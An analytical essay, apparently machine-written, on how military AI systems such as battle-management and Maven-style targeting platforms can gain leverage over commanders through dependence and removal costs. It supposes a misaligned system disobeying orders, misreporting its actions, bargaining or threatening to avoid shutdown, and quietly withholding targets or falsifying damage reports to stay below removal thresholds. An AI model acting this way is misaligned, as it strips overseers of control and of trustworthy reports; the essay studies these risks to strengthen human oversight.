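# Military command structures that give an AI system leverage over its operators

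## Command, delegation and what counts as leverage

Armed forces now use AI systems to nominate targets, sift intelligence, manage supply and direct battles. A system in one of these roles has leverage over its operators when correcting or removing it would mean losses they are unwilling to accept. This leverage matters most if the system pursues aims nobody intended.

Suppose an air headquarters is ten days into a campaign. Its battle-management system matches aircraft to targets and tankers to aircraft for several hundred flights a day. On day seven the commander ordered six tankers kept on the ground as a reserve for rescue missions. A staff officer now notices that the system has kept sending those tankers out, and that entering the order again changes nothing. Nobody at the headquarters knows why. The system has already planned tomorrow's flights, and the officers who used to build such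 plans by hand have moved to other posts. The commander has the authority to switch the system off, but she may lose two days of air operations if she does. Leaving it on means fighting without the reserve she ordered and relying on a system that may not be carrying out other orders either.

### Command, delegation and the kill chain

A commander's right to switch off an AI system comes from her place in the chain of command, the line of commanders along which orders run down and responsibility runs up. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025), a doctrine manual, treats command and control as a designated commander's use of authority over the forces she has for a mission. The term covers the commander, how she delegates, the process that turns her decisions into action, and the people, equipment and communications that carry her orders.

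No commander can decide everything, so she delegates some decisions to subordinates and stays responsible for the result. For instance, the officer who leads a large formation of aircraft is called the mission commander but does not command the units in it. His authority is delegated by the air commander, who can change his mission at any time. Much of this delegated authority is used for battle management, which means directing weapons, sensors and support during an operation. When an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010, one American air operations centre rerouted more than 600 flights carrying over 47,000 people. A battle-management system takes over work of that kind. The U.S. Air Force is developing one that it describes as AI-powered, and the service's definition of the nodes that carry out a commander's orders already includes "people, places, or physical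 objects".

The rest of the doctrine on delegation fits people better than machines. It assumes a subordinate who understands what the commander wants and can answer for his actions. It also assumes, with little discussion, that the commander can replace him. If an officer ignored the order about the tankers, the commander would replace him with a deputy within the hour. The headquarters in the example has no fallback for its system, meaning no other way of doing the same work that is ready for use.

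A strike follows the kill chain, which the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* divides into six steps. If the target is a mobile missile launcher, sensors detect a possible launcher (find), confirm what it is and where it is (fix), and keep it in view (track). Staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law of war and the risk to civilians, and obtain approval (target). A crew carries out the attack (engage), and sensors record the result (assess). The targeting step can take the longest because most of the checks happen then.

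The same manual recommends giving the authority to engage to whichever node has the best information. This is sensible for radar aircraft and forward controllers. But in a headquarters where an AI system has the best information, the rule would favour giving that authority to the AI, though it was probably not written with this case in mind.

Speed has the same effect. Military writers usually explain its value with the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, an idea of the American colonel John Boyd. Each side in a fight observes what is happening, makes sense of it, decides and acts, then starts again. The faster side leaves the other responding to a situation that has already changed. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd used the term by the mid-1970s but sketched the loop only in the 1990s, so it is a rough picture more than a worked-out theory, though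 it helps to show where software is used. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision-support software mainly in the observing and orienting stages, where it turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and then in the deciding stage, where it ranks the options for the human who still makes the decision.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions to a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon is used only while forces carry out a mission, whereas decision support can be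 used throughout the targeting cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. The same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

A setting can determine whether the operator or the system makes a decision. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own.

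Decision-support systems probably matter more for leverage than autonomous weapons do, though public argument has mostly been about the weapons. A headquarters can do without one faulty missile battery much more easily than a system that feeds every desk. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how such a system might be used. An analyst asks for targets and gets a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The chosen target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers a bomb with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of the harm. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk to civilians, using only figures from the system. The paper says such systems "structure the decision space before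 the human enters it", and adds that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover them.

Some military AI systems, such as software that tidies up routine paperwork, have almost no leverage over their operators. Wood and colleagues object to discussing "military AI" in general because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another, and claims about leverage call for the same caution.

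### Formal authority and effective control

The commander with the missing tankers has formal authority over her system, meaning the right to decide, but she may not have effective control, meaning that what she decides is what happens. Economists have studied this gap in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain that a boss who can overrule a subordinate often doesn't because the subordinate knows more.

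In their model, the superior has probability E of learning enough to judge the options herself, and the subordinate has probability e of learning enough to make a well-founded proposal. If the superior is informed, she picks the option she likes best. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e. If a staff can properly check one recommendation in ten, and the system has a sound basis for its recommendation nine times in ten, the system settles 81% of the decisions, even though the commander could have overruled any of them. Overload and urgency raise that share by reducing E.

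The superior has a reason other than laziness to approve blind. Let B be what she gains from her own best option, and let α be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Approving blind brings her αB on average, and doing nothing brings her zero. So she approves even when α is small and she knows that the subordinate's aims fit hers badly. Much as in the tanker problem, she is better off with a plan that wastes her reserve than with no plan.

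The model applies only partly to war. It assumes that the subordinate's preferred option benefits the superior on average, so it doesn't cover a subordinate whose proposals do harm, which is the case people worry about most in war. It also assumes that the superior knows when she is uninformed. Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general, doubts this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He separates the president's authority over nuclear decisions from the communications, facilities and procedures through which the president exercises it. He worries that AI in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems will shape what leaders believe about a crisis without their knowing that AI played any part. A leader would then be approving a machine's proposal while believing she was exercising her own judgment.

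A commander can also lose control without a machine gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it through disruption alone. The commander set a goal, a reserve of six tankers, and cannot achieve it, so in that respect she has lost control.

### Leverage and who holds it

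Leverage is the ability to obtain concessions or escape correction because the other side would lose by refusing or correcting. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) traces the idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that one party's power over another grows with the other's dependence and shrinks with the other's alternatives. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal model of bargaining between humans and AI, reaches a similar result for humans, who have leverage over an AI only if they control something it cannot get elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI system has leverage over a headquarters that cannot get its plans elsewhere. The model assumes that an AI's bargaining power rises with its capability, so it isn't evidence for that claim. If the headquarters switches the system off, it bears the removal cost,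 which is the work that goes undone until a replacement is running, plus the one-off cost and risk of changing over.

The leverage may belong to the vendor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes how a supplier can shape military decisions from outside the chain of command. It can build refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour with an update, or suspend access. Once a force has built its routines around one family of models, even the possibility of losing access shifts bargaining power towards the vendor. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) recounts, for example, how the AI company Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

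The leverage could also belong to a group of people who direct the system. Armies have always needed the cooperation of many officers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order. A small group that controls a system able to do their work needs fewer of them, and gains leverage over the rest of the force or over the government. Little has been written on this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for human disobedience, but it does not offer a finding.

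The last possible holder of leverage is the AI system itself. Its leverage is independent when it comes from the system's own position and conduct rather than from the vendor or the people who direct the system.

When an AI system puts every available tanker in the air, the commander may not be able to tell why. A vendor's update may have changed how the software treats reserves. Officers in the planning cell may have altered a priority to keep the number of strikes up and told nobody. Or the system's training may have left it with a tendency to use every tanker it can. Each cause calls for a different remedy. A government can take a vendor to court or threaten its contracts, and a commander can relieve the officers. If the cause is the system's own tendency, there is nobody to sue or dismiss, and the only remedies are to repair the system, work around it or remove it.

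Leverage here means leverage that the AI system itself holds. Disputes with vendors are evidence of dependence because they show what a force loses, or fears losing, when a model becomes unavailable, and that loss is much the same whoever causes it. They do not show whether an AI system would exploit that dependence, since a company acts for commercial and political reasons that a model may not share.

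### Misaligned systems, and leverage without a motive

A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. A system has aims in this sense if its outputs push steadily towards some result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, after its overseers inadvertently rewarded it for that during training. They distinguish this from sabotage, where an enemy corrupts the training data or feeds the system false inputs. The definition also excludes refusals that the developer deliberately trained into the model, since the developer intended them, and the leverage in that case is the vendor's. How often real systems are misaligned, and how they then behave, are empirical questions that the definition doesn't settle.

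An AI system has structural leverage when its operators tolerate a fault because fixing it would be too disruptive, even though the system makes no threat. Suppose a system's training rewarded targets struck per day, so it treats a parked tanker aircraft as waste and keeps the tankers flying. Fixing this fault would stop air operations for two days, so the staff decide to live with it until the campaign is over. The system can have this leverage without representing the headquarters, the off switch or a bargain between them.

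*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, describes how control can fail when the people in charge see that they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Their reasons include disruption, money, the influence of those who invested in the system, and the reputations of those who chose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation can keep both its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make a system easier to interrupt.

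On this definition, even a bridge has leverage, in a thin sense, over an army that needs to cross it, and armies do tolerate bad bridges. But a misaligned AI system, unlike a bridge, pursues an unintended aim, and it advances that aim each day the staff tolerate the fault. A sufficiently capable system might also change its behaviour in response to how much people need it. If the system had kept flying the six tankers while reporting them as parked, the staff would have had to ask whether it was protecting the fault from correction, and which of its other reports they could still believe.

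## How dependence turns into bargaining power

A commander who finds a fault in her battle-management system has to weigh the damage it will keep doing against what she would lose by removing the system. She will tolerate damage up to the size of that loss.

### The removal-cost model

Let v be the value a force loses each day while it goes without the system's work. Let T be the number of days it needs to restore that work by other means. Let K be the one-off cost and risk of the switch, which includes retraining, lost records and the chance that the enemy attacks in the middle of it. The removal cost is then

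R = vT + K

Now suppose the fault does harm h each day and the campaign has H days left, after which the force can replace the system without time pressure. If left alone, the fault does hH of harm in total. The commander removes the system only if hH > R, so she tolerates any fault that does less harm than R/H a day.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. A headquarters gets 10 units of value a day from its system and has no fallback. If it removed the system, it would need 20 days to rebuild a planning staff and would lose another 50 units in the changeover. The total loss would be 10 × 20 + 50 = 250 units, so with 50 days of the campaign left, it tolerates up to 5 units of harm a day from the system, half the value it gets from it. Another headquarters has the same system but plans by hand one day a week to stay in practice. Its handmade plans are only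 slightly worse, so it would lose 2 units a day for the 5 days it takes to install a replacement, plus 10 in the changeover.

| Headquarters | v | T | K | R | Harm tolerated per day over 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 10 | 20 | 50 | 250 | 5 |
| Practised fallback | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 |

If the tanker fault does 3 units of harm a day, the headquarters with no fallback tolerates it until the campaign ends, while the one that practises a fallback removes the system at once. Both use identical software, but it has about twelve times as much leverage at the first headquarters because of how that headquarters trains its staff.

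An AI system gains structural leverage when staff remove only the faults that do more harm than they are willing to tolerate. After some weeks, the remaining faults are the ones nobody thought worth fixing.

The limit rises as the end of the campaign approaches. With 25 days left, the headquarters with no fallback would tolerate 10 units of harm a day, the system's entire daily value. This is reasonable if the campaign ends on time. But suppose it runs for 100 days and the staff believe throughout that about 25 remain. A fault that does 9 units of harm a day then does 900 units of harm in total, while getting rid of it on the first day would have meant a loss of 250 units.

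The limit also applies only to the harm that staff can see. If they notice half of it, a fault can do 10 units of damage a day before they see 5. A system that misreports what the tankers are doing therefore gains leverage even though it is no harder to remove.

An AI system tends to become harder to remove the longer it is used. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships*, which is about personal assistants, points out that users who switch providers lose the accumulated calibrations and context if they cannot take the records with them. A battle-management system ten days into a campaign holds ten days of small corrections about which crews are tired and which runways are slow to clear. If nobody else has those corrections, T and K have both grown since the first day without anyone deciding to increase them.

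The model leaves out remedies other than removal, which are usually available. If an engineer can delete six tankers from the list of aircraft the system may use, at a loss of 15 units, the commander will tolerate only 15/50 = 0.3 units a day, however large R is. R/H is therefore an upper limit on the system's leverage, and the actual figure is much lower when a repair loses far less than removal would. The model also measures everything in one unit, which suits wasted fuel and missed sorties but not unlawful attacks on civilians, which a commander must stop even if she loses the campaign by doing so.

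### Dependence as power

The removal-cost model is a special case of the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of power. His *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A, which includes the cost to B of turning to an alternative. In the removal-cost model, v measures how much a headquarters wants the system's work, while T and K measure how hard that work is to get from anyone else.

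Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, so A can have power without ever making a demand. In one of his examples, two children have only each other to play with and take turns fairly. When one of them befriends a new child who has moved in, he starts to get his way more often with his old friend. Emerson expected this to happen even if none of the three understood why. His theory covers people and groups, and software may not want anything in the way a child does. But his argument derives A's power from B's dependence using only facts about B, so it also applies when A is software.

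He also distinguished two ways the weaker party can relieve the strain. It can change its values until giving in hurts less, which he called cost reduction, or it can change the dependence itself. Staff who conclude after a week that the rescue reserve was never very important have changed their values. They feel better but are just as exposed to the next fault. Staff who train three officers to plan flights by hand have reduced their dependence on the system, and therefore its leverage over them.

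### Bargaining over the fault

So far the system's fault has been constant, and the commander could only accept it or do without the system. A more capable misaligned system might adjust its behaviour in response to hers, and the two would then in effect be bargaining. The standard account of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over those payoffs.

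Let x be the total harm that the headquarters accepts over the rest of the campaign as the price of keeping the system running. Agreement saves the headquarters the removal cost, so its gain is R − x. Let B be how far the system would give way, in the same units, to avoid being switched off. Its gain is x + B. The two gains always add up to R + B, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the solution is

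x = (R − B) / 2

If the system gains nothing from staying on except the concession, B is zero. The headquarters with no fallback then concedes 125 units (2.5 a day), and the one with a practised fallback concedes 10 (0.2 a day).

A system that bargains therefore gets half of what the commander would tolerate from a fixed fault. A fixed fault amounts to a final offer because the commander can't negotiate over it, so she tolerates anything short of the full removal cost. The even split assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power. In a version of the solution without this assumption, the concession approaches R as the system's bargaining power approaches its maximum.

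Bargaining guarantees a headquarters its disagreement payoff, which may be worse than what it had before it bought the system. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* makes this point about humanity as a whole, but it also applies to a single headquarters. Suppose the old planning staff produced 7 units of value a day by hand, or 350 over 50 days. The system produces 10 a day, and the planners move to other posts. It then develops a fault that does 5 units of harm a day. Keeping it yields 250 units over the next 50 days. Removing it yields nothing for 20 days, then 10 a day for 30 days, minus 50 for the changeover, which is also 250. The headquarters is 100 units worse off than it was with the old staff, but it gains nothing by removing the system.

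Threats make the disagreement payoff worse. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his earlier account to cover them, so that the disagreement point reflects what each side could do to the other as well as what each would have alone. If a system could scramble the supply records while being removed, costing the headquarters another 100 units, the removal cost would rise from 250 to 350. The threat alone, without any damage to the records, would raise the bargained concession from 125 to 175.

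Economists call a similar difficulty in business the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm builds a factory to supply one customer. Once the factory is built, the customer can demand a lower price, because the factory is worth much less in any other use and no contract covers every dispute in advance. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016), the economist Oliver Williamson concluded that firms might make such investments only when the buyer and supplier are part of the same company. An armed force makes this kind of investment when it converts its data, retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures to suit one AI system.

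The business remedy works less well here. A government could remove the vendor's leverage by buying the vendor or building the system itself. But owning a misaligned system gives the government the right to change it, which it usually had already. Ownership doesn't undo the staff's retraining or bring back the old planners, and it leaves v, T and K unchanged.

### What an open threat requires

Everything described so far can happen without the system saying anything. An explicit threat is harder to use because the commander has to believe it. Suppose the system is trying to keep every tanker in the air, and it threatens to stop planning flights unless she gives up her reserve. If she refuses, carrying out the threat would ground those tankers, so she has good reason to doubt that the system would do it.

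The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that threats of this kind work only if the threatener can bind itself in advance. He illustrated such a commitment with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, so a seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

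A disposition fixed in training could commit an AI system to a position, as the bet commits Schelling's buyer. Suppose a system stops planning whenever someone grounds a tanker, even when stopping defeats its own aim, and the staff know this. The decision then rests with the commander, who faces the full consequences of doing without the system. Schelling noticed that the seller can weaken the buyer's position by getting the third party to cancel the bet. Engineers can similarly undo a system's commitments by retraining the model or restoring an earlier version. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, and it warns that this gives people a reason to delegate more. A government that wants an enemy to believe its threats might deliberately make its own system hard to stop. This would give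 the government leverage over the enemy, but it would also give the system some leverage over the government.

To make an explicit threat against its operators, an AI system needs four things:

1. It needs something to withhold or something to do. The removal cost measures what it can withhold, and any damage it could do on the way out comes on top.
2. It must be able to make its conduct depend on the reply. The threat has to come with a promise, since a system that will wreck the schedule whatever the commander decides gives her no reason to concede. Schelling thought promises were often as hard to make convincing as threats.
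3. It needs a way to communicate. This doesn't have to be language. If the flight plan fails each time someone enters the order for a reserve, the staff may get the message. They may also take it for a bug and call an engineer.
4. It has to survive long enough to act. There is a gap between making a threat and carrying it out, and operators who can disconnect the system within the gap, and can bear the loss, have little to fear beyond the loss itself.

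An AI system's threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the system more than the commander. Schelling gave the example of a driver who threatens to smash another driver's old car with his own new one. The driver with the new car has more to lose, but his threat may succeed if the other driver believes it.

Even a system with all four would often do better to make no demands. A commander who thinks she has a software fault plans to fix it after the campaign, when removing the system will be less disruptive. Once she has received a demand, she can't count on that, because a system that bargains now may bargain then, so she has to consider the harm it could do over its whole time in service. If that is 500 days, the harm she will tolerate falls from 5 units a day to 0.5. An open threat also brings in her superiors, who can make removal less disruptive by sending planners and aircraft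 from elsewhere. Structural leverage therefore looks more likely in practice than blackmail, at least while outside help is available and the system can't stop it from arriving.

### The off switch

Operators can usually switch the system off, which is the natural objection to the idea that it has bargaining power. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ethical principles the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 include "governability", which calls for building deactivation protocols into AI systems.

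An off switch makes stopping quick and safe, so it lowers K, but it doesn't change v or T. Suppose K falls from 50 to zero in the headquarters with no fallback. The loss from removing the system is still 10 × 20 = 200, and the staff still tolerate 4 units of harm a day, down from 5. Practising with a fallback brought that figure down to 0.4. A force that can afford only one of the two should probably choose the fallback, though a fallback is of little use if nobody can stop the system.

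Dependence can also persist after a president orders it to end. In 2026 the U.S. military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in its attack on Iran, although the president had told federal agencies to stop doing business with the company (Fortune, 2026).

Operators can threaten to switch a system off, but like any threat, this has to be credible. A commander who would lose 20 days of operations by doing so would hurt herself, just as a system would by grounding its own tankers. A misaligned system capable of modeling her choices can work out that she won't do it. The threat of dismissal works on an officer because a deputy can step in, and the threat of shutdown works the same way only if the commander has a good fallback for the system.

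The problem is worse when harm builds up in small steps. Schelling observed that someone threatened with one large punishment can often get what he wants in instalments, each too small to trigger the punishment. Removing the system is an all-or-nothing punishment of this kind. Suppose ten faults appear over a month and each does 1 unit of harm a day. The staff examine each fault as it appears and leave it because it is well under their limit of 5. Together the faults do 10 units of harm a day, which cancels all the value the system provides. A headquarters can avoid this by keeping a running total of the harm and comparing it with R/H.

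Schelling's advice on resisting threats suggests other remedies. He thought the best defence was to act before the threat is made or, failing that, to commit to acting. Bank vaults have time locks so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. Similarly, higher command could require shutdown whenever the system disobeys a direct order twice, which would take the decision away from the commander whose work the shutdown would disrupt. Schelling also recommended breaking a large threat into small ones, so that the threatener can show early on, with little harm to itself, that it means to carry out the rest. Turning the system off every Sunday and planning by hand follows this advice and keeps the planners in practice. It also shows that the headquarters can manage without the system.

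Timing matters because removing the system tends to become more disruptive the longer it stays. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a two-period model in which humans can halt the transition to a more independent AI after the first period or let it continue. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. They may do so even when both sides could have gained from continuing, because a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. Similarly, a headquarters that is gradually losing the staff who can plan by hand may have good reason to remove a system whose faults are still tolerable, since in two months it will be putting up with much worse. But an officer who proposes two days without air operations over a small fault will have a hard time persuading anyone.

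### When the system depends on people

Another objection is that the dependence is mutual. An AI system needs electricity, data, maintenance and people to tell it what is worth doing. If the headquarters and the system can't do without each other, perhaps neither has much leverage.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that military AI depends on people. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a launcher, and judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Because AI makes prediction easier, it should increase the demand for human judgment, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In war, judgment is hard and reliable data are scarce. Personnel also spend much of their time connecting systems, negotiating access to data and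 working around glitches, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to add to this work.

Lindsay applied the argument to the war in Iran in an essay that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. American forces struck a reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Claude and the targeting system Maven. He argues that the strikes relied on decades of trial and error in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and assessing damage. He also argues that AI can help throughout the targeting cycle only because "countless human personnel everywhere work to keep it running". In his view, the growing military use of AI makes people more important in war.

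He is probably right that these systems would stop without people. But the leverage people could gain by stopping depends on whether anyone can do the system's job, which his argument doesn't need to consider. That job would need planners, and the people who keep a system running are mostly engineers, data managers and analysts. A headquarters may employ more people than ever and still have nobody who can match tankers to aircraft by hand, in which case T is as long as before.

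Cutting off the electricity or the data is another way of switching the system off, and the headquarters loses as much as it would by any other method of removal. The system's need for electricity therefore gives its operators no extra leverage unless the system has something to lose, which is what B measures. Lindsay holds that AI systems intrinsically have no preferences, values or commitments about what happens in the world. If so, B is zero, and such a system would never make a threat but couldn't be deterred by one. His argument is a strong objection to the idea of a machine that blackmails its operators, but it barely affects structural leverage, because a headquarters with no fallback would still tolerate 5 units of harm a day from a fault that nobody intended.

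If a system does act as if it has a stake in staying in service, mutual dependence can cancel its leverage. In the Nash formula, the system gains a concession of (R − B)/2, where R is how much the headquarters would give up to keep the system and B is how much the system would give up to stay. The concession is zero when B equals R. If B is larger, the concession is negative and the system gives way. With a practised fallback, R is 20, so a system with a B of 100 would concede 40 units to its operators, perhaps by accepting limits that get in the way of its aim. With no fallback, the same system would extract 75 units.

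A headquarters has leverage over the system only if it controls something the system can't get elsewhere. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* proves a version of this for human groups that supply an AI. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another, and each gets no more than its disagreement payoff (what it would get without a deal), however badly the AI needs the supply. One headquarters that withholds its data therefore has little leverage over a system that serves twelve others and learns from all of them. If the twelve act together, they have much more leverage, as in the coalitions of weaker parties that Emerson described. The system likewise loses its leverage over the headquarters if a different planning system is ready to take over, provided the replacement doesn't share the fault, which a second copy of the same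 model probably would.

The operators must also be willing to let the relationship break down. Emerson warned that power remains when dependence is equal, because each side can still do the other great harm. If R and B are both 250, neither side concedes anything on balance, but the headquarters loses 250 units in a breakdown. If both are 20, the balance is the same and the headquarters loses only 20. Armed forces that want to be safe from a system's leverage are therefore better off reducing their dependence on it than increasing its dependence on them.

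People are most useful where they can withhold something selectively. A data manager who removes six tankers from the system's feed stops the fault and keeps the flight plan. The loss is far smaller than R, but this is possible only because people still control what goes into the system. This may be the most practical use of Lindsay's point. Wherever a person has to supply data, approve a connection or fix a setting, someone can correct part of the system without removing all of it. There will be fewer such places as AI systems take over their own maintenance and data handling.

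How many chances people have to correct an AI system easily should differ with the task. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to replace people most fully in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the goals are clear. They expect intelligence and planning to need both, with people working hard to guide and check the machine, and they leave strategy and command to humans. If they are right, people have the fewest easy chances to correct a system in logistics, which gets much less public attention than targeting. They also call automation risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and give the example of a weapon that mistakes civilians or friendly troops for targets.

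## Delegated targeting

Most of what the public knows about AI in targeting concerns Maven, the American system used in the war on Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the comparison is right, a commander who switched Maven off during such a campaign would lose roughly nine in ten strikes until her staff found another way of working.

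### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The software platform that grew out of this work, the Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and the positions of friendly units on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth figures that it now has about 80,000 across the US armed forces, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists Iran, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine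 and Yemen as places where it has been used.

Before Maven, staff moved a detection by hand through eight or nine systems to turn it into a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says they now do all of this in one system. This saves a lot of time, but at each transfer a person also looked at the target and could have questioned it.

AI could improve oversight by freeing staff from gathering data, so that they can check each target more carefully. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, says staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, more careful checking would raise E, the chance that the superior knows enough to judge for herself. But this depends on how commanders use the time saved, and in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

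The best public measure of dependence on Maven comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison may overstate the software's benefit. But if it is even roughly right, a corps that lost Maven would have to find and train many hundreds of people to keep the same pace. In the removal-cost model, T is the time this would take.

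### From detection to damage assessment

In the mobile missile launcher example, Maven's computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or rejects each box but can't also check all the footage without boxes. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Hardly anyone therefore reviews what the system misses, so a misaligned system could withhold a target at this step with little risk that anyone would notice.

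Ordinary errors would help to hide the omission. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has improved since, but the 60% figure can serve as an illustration. A system that finds each launcher with probability 0.6 finds 60 out of 100 on average, and chance alone can easily move the number anywhere between 50 and 70. If the system held back five, even staff who knew the true total would probably blame chance or the weather.

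The next step is to fix the launcher. Maven shows the analyst other data about the site, and language models can go through documents and look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections. The analyst approves an identification, but software has helped choose the evidence she sees. A system could distort her judgment by leaving out the one document that contradicts the rest, even if it didn't alter any images.

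Tracking uses the same computer vision, and people watch the most important feeds. If the software dropped the launcher's track on purpose, few people would ask why, because analysts often lose vehicles that drive under bridges or into garages.

Maven probably has the most influence in the targeting step. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can use it to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. Once an officer picks a target, such as a launcher, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. People still make the choice and approve it. But if the system has learned to favour easily confirmed targets, as in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, it could rank a launcher fortieth on a day when the force has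 aircraft for thirty strikes. The launcher would then be left out without the commander ever having considered it.

When a crew engages the target, a misaligned system might be able to trigger an attack as well as influence one. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that once a human approves a target, the company's software can make the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In an example Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, the software sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. A system with that connection could send the pilot a target that nobody had approved, or an approved target with altered coordinates. The pilot could refuse, but may have seen none of the evidence and would normally assume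 that somebody at headquarters had.

Damage assessment is the last step. According to Klare, Maven can use Claude to review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Palantir added Claude in late 2024, and the Pentagon has since ordered it removed from its systems. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. If the system reported a wrecked launcher as intact, it could trigger a second strike on the same spot. It could also take an intact launcher off the target list by reporting it as wrecked. Distorted assessments also hide faults at every other step, because a headquarters relies on damage assessment to learn that it has been hitting the wrong things. A system that both nominates targets and assesses the results could keep the harm its staff can see well below the level at which they would remove the system.

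### A thousand targets in a day

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. A campaign of that size may leave little room for human review.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one person spent 20 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews would take 333 hours in total. That would require 28 people on 12-hour shifts, with about 14 working at any one time. Over the whole 38 days the average was about 342 targets a day, which at 20 minutes each would have required about five reviewers at any one time.

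This suggests that 20 minutes a target was feasible, since 28 people is a small number for a headquarters running a war, though it does not show how Central Command actually staffed its review. But 28 is more than the entire cell in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. A 20-person cell with half its members on duty at any time would have 240 working hours a day, or about 14 minutes for each of a thousand targets if they did nothing else. With the same shifts, a cell of 2,000 would have had 24 working hours for each target.

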